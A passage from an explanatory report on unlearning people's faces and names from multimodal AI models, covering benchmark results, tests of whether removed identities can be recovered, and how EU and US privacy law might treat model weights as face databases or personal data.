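The side effects differed more. Changing only the encoder lowered accuracy on picture questions about celebrities from 47.4% to 38.3%, while the other edit lowered it only to 46.5%. We would expect this kind of damage from the overlap. AIM's limits on each weight may prevent most of it, since accuracy for celebrities on the same benchmark fell only from 52.4% to 51.3%. But AIM also caused little forgetting on that benchmark, where accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell from 39.2% to 35.2%.

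Editing the encoder can't remove the information that the language model stores under Adler's name. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest combining AIM with an unlearning method for the language model when the removal should also cover text. Neither team's main comparison includes the other's method, so it is unclear which of the two works better under equal conditions.

### Removing real celebrities

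A model learns fictitious people in a short round of fine-tuning, often from one portrait each. Real celebrities are a harder test of unlearning because the model learns them from many pictures during its original training. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2024) introduces SLUG, a method that removed such people from CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 by changing a single layer.

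For each celebrity, they collected 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures from LAION-400M. They computed two gradients once: one for separating the person's pictures from their captions, and one for the ordinary CLIP loss on about 7,900 other pictures. For each layer l, they calculated

importance(l) = ‖forget gradient in l‖ / ‖weights of l‖

alignment(l) = cos(forget gradient in l, retain gradient in l)

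SLUG changes a single layer that has high importance, so that a small change separates the face from the name, and low alignment, so that the change has little effect on other pictures. It moves that layer's weights in a straight line and tries ten step sizes, narrowing the range each time, to find one that removes the person with little other damage.

CLIP's accuracy in naming the targeted celebrity fell from 73.05% to 0%. Its accuracy on a broader celebrity test fell only from 61.4% to 58.3%, and its accuracy on a standard image classification test hardly changed. Gradient ascent also cut accuracy on the targeted celebrity to 0%, but it lowered accuracy on the broader celebrity test to 53.9% at the gentler of two settings and to 24.9% at the stronger one.

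Cai and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 unlearn ten celebrities, one at a time, by changing one layer of its image encoder and leaving the language model unchanged. The model's average accuracy at naming them, tested on 100 pictures of each, fell from 99.5% to 2.8%. The 99.5% is far above the 9.6% that Caldarella and colleagues measured for the same model across 500 celebrities, probably because the ten, who include Barack Obama and Taylor Swift, are exceptionally famous.

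The edits made the model worse at other visual tasks. On a general test of visual perception, the average score fell by about 13%, from 1,481 to 1,296, and removing Lady Gaga lowered it by 20%. Scores on two other tests of visual skills fell less, from 61.3 to 60.2 and from 63.0 to 60.0. This again fits the finding that the encoder uses many of the same weights for recognizing people and for other visual tasks. Cai and colleagues give examples of LLaVA-1.5 still naming other celebrities, but these general tests don't measure how many it could no longer name.

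Few private individuals have 1,000 captioned pictures online, which would make SLUG harder to apply to them. Fewer pictures might be enough, especially if the model learned the person from only a few dozen, but these experiments don't test that. Cai and colleagues don't claim to have erased the celebrities completely, since a model that no longer answers a direct question may still reveal the person in response to an indirect one.

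## Tests of whether an unlearned person can still be recovered

Someone might recover an unlearned person by asking the model indirect questions, training it further or compressing it. Researchers have started to test all three methods, mostly with invented people.

### Refusals that looked like forgetting

In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built FIUBench, an early benchmark of this kind, from 400 computer-generated faces. They gave each face an invented name, address, health record and criminal history, and had GPT-4o write 20 questions about each person, 8,000 in all. They fine-tuned two open models on all 400 people and then made each model unlearn 20 of them (5%). For comparison, they trained reference models on only the other 380.

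Besides the original questions, they used two harder tests. The extraction test asks each question in three other wordings. The membership test looks at the probabilities the model gives to the pieces a₁, a₂, … of an answer. It takes the set M of the least probable pieces and averages their log-probabilities:

score = (1/|M|) Σ log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), summed over the pieces in M

An answer the model has learned should contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability, so a high score suggests that the model still holds the knowledge. The table gives the results for the smaller model, LLaVA-Phi, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is GPT-4o mini's rating of answers about the people whose information the model should retain.

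| Method | Right details, original questions | Right details, reworded questions | Membership score | Answers about retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the 20 people | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 83.3 |
| Refusal training | 6.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 | 33.6 |
| KL minimization | 41.2 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

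After refusal training, the model gave even fewer correct details than the reference model, which had never learned these people but guessed some details correctly. A score below that level is a sign of refusal rather than forgetting. The membership score of 64.2 also suggests this, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the private knowledge was still in the model. But they describe the test as scoring the "generated answer", an ambiguous phrase that weakens the membership result. If it means the model's own reply, a confident refusal would also get a high score.

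Gradient ascent came close to the reference model on all three measures of forgetting, but it ruined the answers about everyone else. Rewording the questions made little difference for most methods, but this is a mild test because the reworded questions are still about the same fact and the same face.

### Four kinds of question about one person

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, test more indirect ways to recover an unlearned person with their benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench. They expanded profiles from their earlier benchmark, MultiPriv, into 60 synthetic people with 25 personal details and about 24 images each. The images show faces, fingerprints, documents and scenes that connect one person to another. They trained six open models on 10,050 direct questions and answers about these people. After unlearning, they tested the models with 4,860 questions,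 81 per person.

One of the 60 is Anna Schmidt, whose friend Maria Rodriguez also has a profile. During training, the models learned to name Schmidt from her face, to give her ID number and to say that the two women are friends. Suppose a developer now has to remove Schmidt. The benchmark checks the result with four kinds of question:

- Attribute access (42 questions) asks for a detail about Schmidt, such as her ID number, given her name, face or fingerprint.
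- Identity access (22 questions) goes from the evidence to the person. It might ask whose ID number this is, or whose document this is when the name on it is masked.
- Identity binding (8 questions) presents two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs of Schmidt or her face and a medical record, and asks whether they belong to the same person.
- Identity reconstruction (9 questions) uses relationships. It might ask who Schmidt's friend is, or how the person in a picture is connected to her.

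Identity access most closely resembles a face database search because both start with evidence and end with a name. Reconstruction is hard to prevent because a relationship involves two people. If Schmidt is unlearned but Rodriguez is not, the model's remaining information about Rodriguez may still identify Schmidt.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the people

Sun and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods, one of them in three versions. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B with five of the 60 people as unlearning targets. Two versions of MMUnlearner are included, one that changes weights in the language model and one that changes them in the image encoder. Sun and colleagues adapted R2MU from a method for text-only reasoning models. The last column shows direct recall (attribute access) for the other 55 people, whose information the model should retain.

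| Version of the model | Attribute access | Identity access | Binding | Reconstruction | Retained people, direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the people | 10.5% | 20.9% | 0% | 24.4% | 9.5% |
| After learning them | 98.6% | 70.0% | 100% | 71.1% | 100% |
| NPO | 97.1% | 70.0% | 100% | 68.9% | 100% |
| MMUnlearner, language model | 44.8% | 49.1% | 100% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| MMUnlearner, image encoder | 50.5% | 55.5% | 100% | 48.9% | 89.8% |
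| R2MU | 12.4% | 20.9% | 0% | 24.4% | 9.1% |

NPO had almost no effect here. R2MU removed the most information, but it also erased the people the model was supposed to retain, leaving as little information about them as before the model had learned anything. MMUnlearner was the most selective. Applied to the language model, it cut direct recall from 98.57% to 44.76%, but reconstruction was 75.56%, slightly higher than before unlearning.

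The first row matters because the untrained model already answered about a quarter of the reconstruction questions. Some answers, such as "friend", are easy to guess, and the scoring accepts any reply that contains the right answer. A fairer measure is the share of the learned improvement that survives:

remaining share = (after unlearning − before learning) / (after learning − before learning)

For MMUnlearner in the language model, this gives 39% for attribute access, 57% for identity access and 110% for reconstruction. The five people account for only 45 reconstruction questions, so the rise from 71.1% to 75.6% comes from two more correct answers. This result shows that this kind of knowledge survived, but not that it increased.

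On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the same method left accuracy at 33.3% on reconstruction questions and 14.3% on direct recall. The untrained 8B model scored 28.9% and 8.1%, so only about 11% and 7% of the accuracy gained in training remained. Sun and colleagues take the gap between reconstruction and direct recall as evidence that reconstruction remains an effective way to recover a person, but the untrained model had a similar gap. The method also reduced direct recall for the retained people from 100% to 64%.

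The results for the 2B model are harder to interpret. After MMUnlearner, its reconstruction score was 46.7%, above the 27.8% reported for the untrained model. But 27.8% of 45 questions would be 12.5 correct answers, which is impossible as a count. In the experiment with one forgotten person, the untrained model got about 57% of all the reconstruction questions right. If 57% is the correct baseline, the unlearned model did no better than one that had never learned these people.

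The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 also started high, scoring 62% and 67% on reconstruction for the five people before learning anyone. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the scores fell to between 13% and 33%. Unlearning is meant to make the model treat a person as a stranger, so scores far below that starting point also miss the goal.

Even the untrained model is only a rough reference, because learning the other 55 people teaches a model how to phrase its answers and which answers are common. For example, 41 of the 60 people take no medication. Across 15 tests of MMUnlearner, at least one way of asking still produced the right medication in 98.7% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the ID number, which is unique to each person. Comparing the unlearned model with one trained on only the 55 people would separate memory from good guesses. Sun and colleagues trained such models for their version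 of NPO but don't report the scores.

### A model that always says yes

On Qwen3-VL-2B, unlearning seemed to worsen one privacy risk. The binding score for the forgotten people rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5% with the three versions of MMUnlearner, and to 77.5% with gradient difference. Sun and colleagues interpret the increase as a greater risk that the model will link separate pieces of evidence about a person.

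Most of these results fit a simpler explanation, which is that unlearning probably made the model more inclined to answer yes in general. All the binding questions use matched pairs, so a model that always answers yes scores 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B did this on all 480 binding questions before it had learned any of the people. After unlearning, Qwen3-VL-2B's score for the retained people also rose, from 34% to between 54% and 74%.

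This explanation doesn't work for Qwen3-VL-8B. When MMUnlearner changed its language model, binding rose from 65% to 77.5% for the forgotten people but fell from 52% to 30% for the retained ones. The rise is only five answers out of 40, though. Adding pairs that show two different people, as face-matching benchmarks do, would settle the question.

### From a detail back to the name

Reversing the question gives better evidence of incomplete removal. Sun and colleagues tested facts that the models had known in both directions, such as Schmidt's ID number and whose number it was. After MMUnlearner changed the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model could still give the detail for the person in 40% of cases, but it could name the person from the detail in 100%. For the 8B model, the figures were 4% and 60%. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. It could no longer name the person from the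 detail in any case, but it could still give the detail for the person in 20%.

Recovery also depends on how the question identifies the person. After unlearning with the same method, Qwen3-VL-2B still gave 25% of the details it had known when asked by name, 41% when shown a fingerprint and 55% when shown a face. At least one of the three worked for 71% of the details. Someone who tries several kinds of cue will therefore recover more than any single test suggests, and a developer who tests only written names could miss much of what the model still reveals when shown a photograph.

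### Further training can bring people back

People often train open models further, which can undo unlearning even if nobody intends it. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested this by making the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget 100 celebrities, then training it on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often a recognition program identified the erased person in the generated pictures, for five of the seven unlearning methods.

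| Method | After unlearning | After further training on other people |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The further training included no pictures of the erased celebrities, so the generator must have kept most of what it needed to draw them. EraseDiff is the clearest case, because a test right after unlearning would have found nothing. Suriyakumar and colleagues show mathematically that, in a simplified linear model, some of an erased concept returns whenever further training changes the weights in directions that overlap with it. Training on pictures of other celebrities is likely to cause such changes.

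UCE held up far better. It directly calculates a change to the weights that connect words to the picture, so that a celebrity's name leads to something general such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect this is why it is more robust. The result doesn't show that the face has gone, since a generator can stop linking the name to the face and still be able to draw it.

Newer work on image generators finds the same problem for things other than people. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that erased objects return in high quality after brief further training. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from a generator and then trained it on four pictures of a dog. When guns had been erased with a method called ESD, this training raised the share of prompts that produced a gun from 2% to 24%. Their own method, which leaves the most stable parts of the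 network unchanged during erasure, limited the rise to 6%. They acknowledge that no existing method of this kind guarantees protection against someone who deliberately teaches the erased concept again.

Ko and colleagues tested recovery in Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model that answers in words. They trained unlearned versions of the model on 10% to 30% of the forgotten people and checked whether knowledge of the others came back. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, the share of correct answers about the others rose by 19.7 percentage points on average, and by 30.4 points in the strongest test. The rise was 8.7 points with NPO, 4.7 with gradient difference, 4.3 with KL minimization and 2.3 with their own method, PAVA.

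PAVA's result is a better sign than KL minimization's low figure, because KL minimization had removed little in the first place and PAVA had removed much more. However, the test used few questions, so one or two answers could account for the differences between the best methods. Further training on similar profiles can also make a model better at guessing, so some improvement is possible without any hidden memory. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes checking this by giving the same further training to an unlearned model and a model that never learned the people, then comparing how they change.

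### Compression can round the changes away

Weight compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can reverse unlearning. With N bits per weight, the compressed values lie a distance Δ apart:

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8 and the model keeps four bits for each, so the rounding step Δ is 0.1. Unlearning has moved one weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Compression rounds both values to 0.5, which erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original, including the information it stored about the person. Methods that change many weights slightly are therefore the most vulnerable to compression. Pruning, which sets neurons to zero, should survive better because zero is usually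 more than one rounding step from the old value.

Compressing a text-only model can undo some of its unlearning, and the effect can be large. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), four-bit compression raised a knowledge score from 2.1 to 30.3 on material that NPO had removed. But *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests a method whose results mostly held after four-bit compression. Remaining knowledge of the forgotten books fell by 5.4 points, although remaining knowledge of the forgotten news rose by 9.4 points.

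These experiments concern written text, so they don't show how often compression brings back the link between a face and a name. But the rounding works the same way in any network, and *Open-MMUnlearning* includes a test that compares a multimodal model's unlearning score before and after compression. Such a test would be sensible for any open model, since users often compress these models to run them on their own computers.

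### Invented people and real ones

Nearly all this evidence on multimodal models comes from invented people that the models were trained on shortly before unlearning, not from real people learned during the original training.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning in LLaVA-1.5-13B on 50 fictional people from a recent round of fine-tuning and, separately, on 20 real celebrities the model had already learned well. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO. Accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell in both cases. Unlearning the fictional people lowered the model's score on a general test of visual abilities by at most about 10%, but unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

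Kawakami and colleagues suggest that the original training ties a celebrity to many other things the model knows, which makes it hard to remove only that person. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they report using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, only in the experiments with fictional people, and LoRA itself may have limited the damage. A collapse also isn't inevitable, since Cai and colleagues removed single celebrities from a smaller LLaVA-1.5 model with far less damage.

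Tests on invented people probably make unlearning look too easy for other reasons as well. A developer who removes Anna Schmidt has every record that mentions her, but nobody has a complete list of a real person's pictures in a web dataset. In IDUnlearn-Bench, the image encoder and connecting network also stayed unchanged while the models learned the 60 people, so all the new knowledge went into the language model. By contrast, CLIP can link real celebrities' faces to their names without a language model. Ko and colleagues also warn that knowledge from tidy profiles may be easier to locate than knowledge reinforced by many web pages.

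Forgetting also looks easier when models learned the invented people badly, and *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) finds this problem in existing benchmarks. IDUnlearn-Bench largely avoids it for direct recall, where the models reached almost 100%, but they learned only 13% to 33% of the answers about how a pictured person was connected to someone else.

Results with invented people are probably too optimistic for celebrities. For private individuals, it is less clear whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic. A model in IDUnlearn-Bench learns each person from about 167 questions and answers, in up to ten rounds of training. Someone with a few dozen captioned photographs online would leave a weaker trace, which might be easier to remove. Ma and colleagues chose invented people partly to imitate private information that appears rarely in training data. But their benchmark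 doesn't test information from the original training, so it can't show whether the imitation is accurate.

Most benchmarks also remove everyone at once, so they don't test repeated requests. When Kawakami and colleagues removed 50 fictional people in five rounds of ten, the model lost almost all its general abilities by the end. A company that receives deletion requests every week would face this problem even if each removal worked well on its own.

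Synthetic people still have an important advantage because the researchers know exactly what the model learned about them. They can check every answer and ask about medical records without exposing anyone. With a real celebrity, a correct answer after unlearning could come from a page nobody knew was in the training data. If a method has every record about a synthetic person and still can't remove as much knowledge as a model would have about a celebrity, it will probably do no better when records are missing. Success with synthetic people is much weaker evidence that a method will work on real ones.

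Researchers could combine the strengths of both approaches by adding captioned photographs of chosen people to a web dataset and then training a model from scratch, as Hintersdorf and colleagues did with actors in CLIP. A second model trained without these people would be the exact reference for unlearning. Training both is practical for a small CLIP model, and the experiment would test whether unlearning removes a face and name learned from scattered captions instead of a prepared profile.

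## Whether the law treats such a model as a face database

Whether a developer has to remove Ruth Adler from a model depends on how the law classifies the model's weights. The most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which bans one way of building face recognition databases, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs information about identifiable people. The AI Act's ban probably doesn't cover a trained model, but the GDPR may.

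### The EU ban on scraping faces

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of faces from the web or from CCTV recordings. Scraping means collecting material automatically. The ban covers putting such a system on the EU market, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. It took effect on February 2, 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

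EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this ban. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* dates the changes to July 27 and says they did not suspend existing prohibitions. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

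The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban in Article 5(1)(e) to apply. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system; its purpose must be to create or expand a facial recognition database; AI tools must fill that database by untargeted scraping; and the pictures must come from the internet or CCTV. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the article differently.

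The Commission defines a database as any collection of information "specially organized for rapid search and retrieval by a computer". A facial recognition database can match a face in a picture against a stored set of faces. A database qualifies if someone can use it for face recognition, even if that is not its only purpose.

Scraping is untargeted if it collects as much as possible without looking for particular people. Scraping for one criminal or a defined group of victims is targeted, so this article doesn't ban it. But a company can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everyone. By the same reasoning, a search with 500,000 terms, like the one OpenAI used to collect CLIP's training data, would hardly count as targeted.

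### Faces collected to train other models

The Commission also discusses two kinds of scraping that fall outside the ban. One is for collections of faces that nobody uses to recognize people, such as datasets for training or testing AI models "where the persons are not identified". The other is for models that generate pictures of fictitious people. The Commission excludes these generators because they don't lead to the recognition of real persons.

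Neither exclusion clearly fits a model that names people. Web datasets such as LAION-400M contain many captions with names, so some of the people pictured are identified. The reason for excluding image generators doesn't apply to a model that can recognize a real politician. The guidelines don't discuss a model that learns to name people as a side effect of training.

The ban applies to a training set or model outside these exclusions only if it meets all four conditions.

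### Clearview, CLIP and an assistant that refuses

The table applies the conditions to three cases. For CLIP, it assumes a version trained on LAION's public data.

| Condition | Clearview AI | Open CLIP model | Hosted assistant that refuses to name people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system on the market or in use | Yes, if the Act covers its activities | Not the weights alone | Yes |
| A facial recognition database | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
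| Untargeted scraping with AI tools | Yes | Untargeted, but AI's role is unclear | Depends on how the developer collected its data |
| Pictures from the internet or CCTV | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trained on web pictures |

Clearview is the easy case because its business matches the Commission's own example almost exactly. In that example, a company scrapes faces from social media, stores them with their web addresses and sometimes names, and converts them into numbers for later comparison. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. However, if a company built its database before the ban and no longer expands it through AI-enabled scraping, Article 5(1)(e) doesn't apply, though data protection law does.

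An open CLIP model is harder to classify. Its weights can link thousands of celebrities' faces to their names, which supports calling them a database in the Commission's functional sense. But training organized the weights to match pictures with captions of every kind, and they contain no stored faces to compare a new picture with. The more natural reading is that they are not a database.

The ban in Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act also covers only AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from AI models because systems add components such as a user interface. The Commission says the ban doesn't apply when no AI system is involved in the scraping. LAION took its image links from Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, and later used CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that didn't match. It is unclear whether that filtering counts as involving an AI system in the scraping.

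The training data is closer to a face database than the model is. If someone ran face recognition software over LAION's pictures and stored the templates with the names from the captions, the result would be a gallery much like Clearview's.

The assistant is clearly an AI system, but the question is again whether its weights are a database. If they are not, the ban doesn't apply, whether or not the assistant refuses to name people. If they are, refusal may be a weak defense, because the Commission asks whether someone *can* use the database for face recognition, and a disguised request may still produce a name.

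Lawmakers could have dealt with this as they did in the new ban on intimate images, which covers systems whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless they have adequate safeguards. Article 5(1)(e) contains no such test. A similar test for faces would require regulators to examine both what a model can do and how well its refusals work.

An assistant might instead search the web for a face. The Commission treats this as targeted scraping and doubts that the matches would form a database. This reasoning does not apply to a face search site that keeps its own index of scraped faces.

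The AI Act's rules for face recognition outside this ban cover remote biometric identification, which Article 3 defines as comparing a person's biometric data with a reference database. A model that names people from its weights fits this definition poorly too. Systems that do meet it are generally high-risk, and the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for them to December 2, 2027.

### Whether weights contain personal data

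The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is held in a database. If a model's weights contain such information, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping and distributing them, and the people concerned have rights over them.

The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

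- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, and
- that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the technology available. They should hold a public model to a higher standard of resistance to attacks than one that only a company's employees can reach. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer can't document that its measures work, the authority may find a breach of the GDPR on that ground alone.

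The EDPB never considers a model anonymous if it was designed to provide personal data from its training. This could include an assistant whose developer deliberately trained it to name public figures.

The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner, a German regional authority, had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. The models split the name "Mia Müller" into the pieces "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and their weights record, for example, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. The authority argues that this is a fact about language rather than about a woman called Mia Müller. By contrast, the EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property.

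The authority also doubts that extraction attacks change this. A model might produce a true statement by coincidence, and ruling this out requires comparing the output with the training data, which is rarely public. Attacks also take expertise and money and may be illegal, so they may not count as reasonable means. The Danish authority took a similar view in 2023 and compared a model to a statistical report.

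These arguments are weaker for faces. The Hamburg paper discusses only text. A model that names Ruth Adler in a new photograph has connected her face with her name, which is more than learning which syllables usually follow each other. The authority says language models lack this kind of targeted link to a person. A tester can also check the answer without the training data, by using a photograph of someone whose name is already known. Coincidence is also implausible when an attack finds the right names among a million candidates.

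The authority could still reply that a model generates the name anew instead of looking it up. It points out that training data, unlike encrypted text, can't be fully restored from a model's weights with a key. But information doesn't have to be a complete copy to be personal data. The EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even in a form that hides the connection, and a single name is enough.

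The two positions give different weight to the same experiments.

| Evidence | EDPB's test | Hamburg's view |
|---|---|---|
| Names extracted from open CLIP models | Strong evidence against anonymity, since anyone can download the weights | Not proof of storage, and the attack may take disproportionate effort |
| Identity membership inference | One of the attacks a developer should test against | Shows only that someone was probably in the training data |
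| Refusals that users can get around | May reduce the risk from queries, but not from direct access to the weights | Help control the output, which the GDPR does cover |
| Unlearning that indirect questions can undo | The person's data may still be in the model | No right to removal from the weights in the first place |

On the EDPB's test, a CLIP model that reveals celebrities' names to anyone who downloads it is very unlikely to be anonymous. The lack of evidence about private individuals doesn't help its developer, because a significant risk for one person is enough to fail the test. Evidence about private individuals would matter if one of them made a claim, since they would have to show that the model contains data about them.

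A hosted assistant might be less likely to be treated as a face database if outsiders can't reach its weights and its refusals are hard to get around. But the EDPB also considers access by the developer itself and unintended disclosure of the model, so a high refusal rate wouldn't be enough to decide the question.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It compares the prompt to a key and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. For a model that accepts pictures, a photograph with the question "Who is this?" is a very likely prompt.

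The dispute also matters to companies that use someone else's model. On the Hamburg view, a company can store a language model without any duties under data protection law, and the developer's unlawful training doesn't make the company's use of the model unlawful. The EDPB expects the company to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that this check would take considerable effort. National authorities must take the EDPB's opinion into account, so it carries more weight than a discussion paper from one of them, but only the courts can settle the question.

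### Copyright rulings as an analogy

In copyright cases, courts have considered the similar question of whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of German song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models output them in recognizable form. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as numbers spread across the weights. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store its training images.

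Both are first-instance rulings, and they are only analogies here because copyright protects the lyrics or the photograph, while data protection law concerns information about the person. A model can link Adler's face to her name without containing a copy of any photograph of her, so a developer that defeated a copyright claim like Getty's could still lose under the GDPR. The Munich ruling is the more useful comparison because the court inferred what the weights contain from what users can extract from them, much as the EDPB does.

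### When a face is biometric data

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data. Article 4(14) defines this as personal data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. A face template qualifies, but under recital 51 an ordinary photograph by itself does not. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

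For a multimodal model, the purpose may be decisive. A developer that trains on captioned pictures can argue that the model is meant to describe the world, not to identify people, but that argument is much harder to make for a service that names people on request. It is also uncertain whether the model meets the technical part of the definition, because an image encoder's vector represents the whole picture and may or may not contain enough information to identify a face. Tests of how well these vectors distinguish people, especially with the background removed, would be relevant evidence.

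The EDPB's opinion leaves this question open but cites a strict ruling by the EU's highest court. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Having a picture online also doesn't by itself mean that a person has deliberately made sensitive data public. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR and doesn't require unique identification, so the same vector could be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

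Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers any "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. A company must inform people in writing and get their written release before it collects such a scan. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless.

In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal court in Illinois held that a face template can fall under the law even if a company made it from a photograph. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't protect a man's "face signature" because it couldn't identify him. The man had no Facebook account, and Facebook had computed the signature when his friends uploaded pictures of him.

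Neither case involved a multimodal model, but the reasoning in *Zellmer* suggests that it would matter whether the model can identify the person. A model's vector for a stranger's face it has never learned resembles Facebook's signature. Adler has a better argument if the model has learned her face, because the vector then leads to her name. She would still have to persuade a court that an encoder trained on whole pictures "scans" the geometry of her face.

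### The rulings against Clearview AI

European authorities were able to act against Clearview without relying on the AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three of their decisions. Italy fined the company €20 million in February 2022, banned further collection and ordered it to erase data on people in Italy. France also fined it €20 million in October 2022, and the Netherlands fined it about €30 million in September 2024. The authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for its processing, had unlawfully processed biometric data, and had failed to respect people's rights of access and erasure.

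In the United Kingdom, the case against Clearview has so far been about jurisdiction. The data protection authority fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that UK data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

In 2021, an Illinois state court refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Clearview by the civil liberties group ACLU, rejecting the company's defense that free speech protected its faceprints. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database and to stop serving Illinois authorities for five years. In a separate class action, a federal judge in March 2025 approved a settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company instead of a fixed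 sum.

These cases offer limited guidance on multimodal models. Clearview deliberately built a searchable gallery of templates, so nobody had to run an extraction attack to show that it held personal data. A deletion order may also not be enough, even when deletion is technically simple. In 2023, the French authority ordered Clearview to pay a further €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it had complied with its deletion order.

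### What the right to erasure could require

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. Adler could rely on it if the developer had processed her data unlawfully, for example, or if she objected and the developer had no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. A senator who wants their widely published face erased from a model would therefore probably have a weaker case than a private individual.

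If she succeeds, the developer's easiest step is to delete her pictures and captions from the training set. This keeps her out of future models but doesn't change the current one. On the Hamburg view, her rights cover the training data and the assistant's input and output, but not the weights. The developer could then comply by stopping the assistant from naming her.

A filter that protects only Adler has to recognize her. If it does so with a stored template of her face, the developer has created a small face database. Refusing to name anyone avoids this problem.

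If the weights contain Adler's data, as they may under the EDPB's approach, a filter does not remove it. The EDPB suggests letting people report what a model has memorized and how to reproduce it, so that the developer can try suitable unlearning methods. Adler could submit a photograph and the question that produced her name. The EDPB lists unlearning among voluntary measures that can reduce the impact on people, and describes techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data. The word "attempt" is justified, because indirect questions or further training can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

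If a developer has broken the law, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, so authorities have to weigh the risk to people and the seriousness of the breach against technical feasibility and cost. They may consider retraining as an alternative. Destroying a large model because it recognizes one mayor would be hard to justify. It would be easier to justify if the developer had unlawfully trained the model on millions of people's pictures and had no reliable way to remove them.

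Downloaded copies are a further problem. Article 19 requires a company to tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer who releases open weights often doesn't know who has them, and notifying those people wouldn't change their copies.

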